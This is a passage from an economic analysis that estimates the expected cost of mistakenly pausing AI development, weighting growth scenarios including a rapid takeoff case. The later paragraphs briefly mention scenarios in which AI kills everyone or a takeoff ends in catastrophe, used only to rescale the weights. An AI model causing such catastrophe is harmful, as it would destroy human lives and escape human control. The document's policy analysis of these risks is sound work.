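| Average net cost | $1.3 trillion | $14.8 trillion |
| Share of the average from the takeoff case | 30 percent | 88 percent |

Under the economists' weights, the takeoff case is the least likely, with a chance of about one in seventy, but it accounts for almost a third of the average cost. That average is 2.6 times the cost of the most likely case. If life years are not discounted, the average rises to $8 trillion, and the takeoff case accounts for 89 percent of the economists' average too.

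Better forecasts of AI progress would not settle which weights to use. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights that only 5.2 percent of the variance in the panel's forecasts lies between the progress scenarios. The panel disagrees mainly about AI's economic effects, which is why "rapid progress" corresponds mainly to the strong case for the economists and to the takeoff case for Bayesian Investor.

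The weights also need correcting for a mistaken pause, because they cover all the ways AI might develop, including those in which the alarm would have been right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, compares growth scenarios that run from a modest boost to 30 percent a year. One of them follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth until AI kills everyone. Anyone who borrows such a set has to drop that scenario and rescale the weights on the others.

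The correction can be large. If a takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, only a quarter of the 49 percent that Bayesian Investor assigns to a takeoff counts as a false alarm. After the remaining weights are rescaled to total 100 percent, the benign takeoff has a weight of 19 percent and the average cost falls from $14.8 trillion to $8.0 trillion. The benign takeoff still accounts for 64 percent of the lower average. Neither average is enough to set a threshold for pausing, because that also requires the cost of not pausing when the danger is real.
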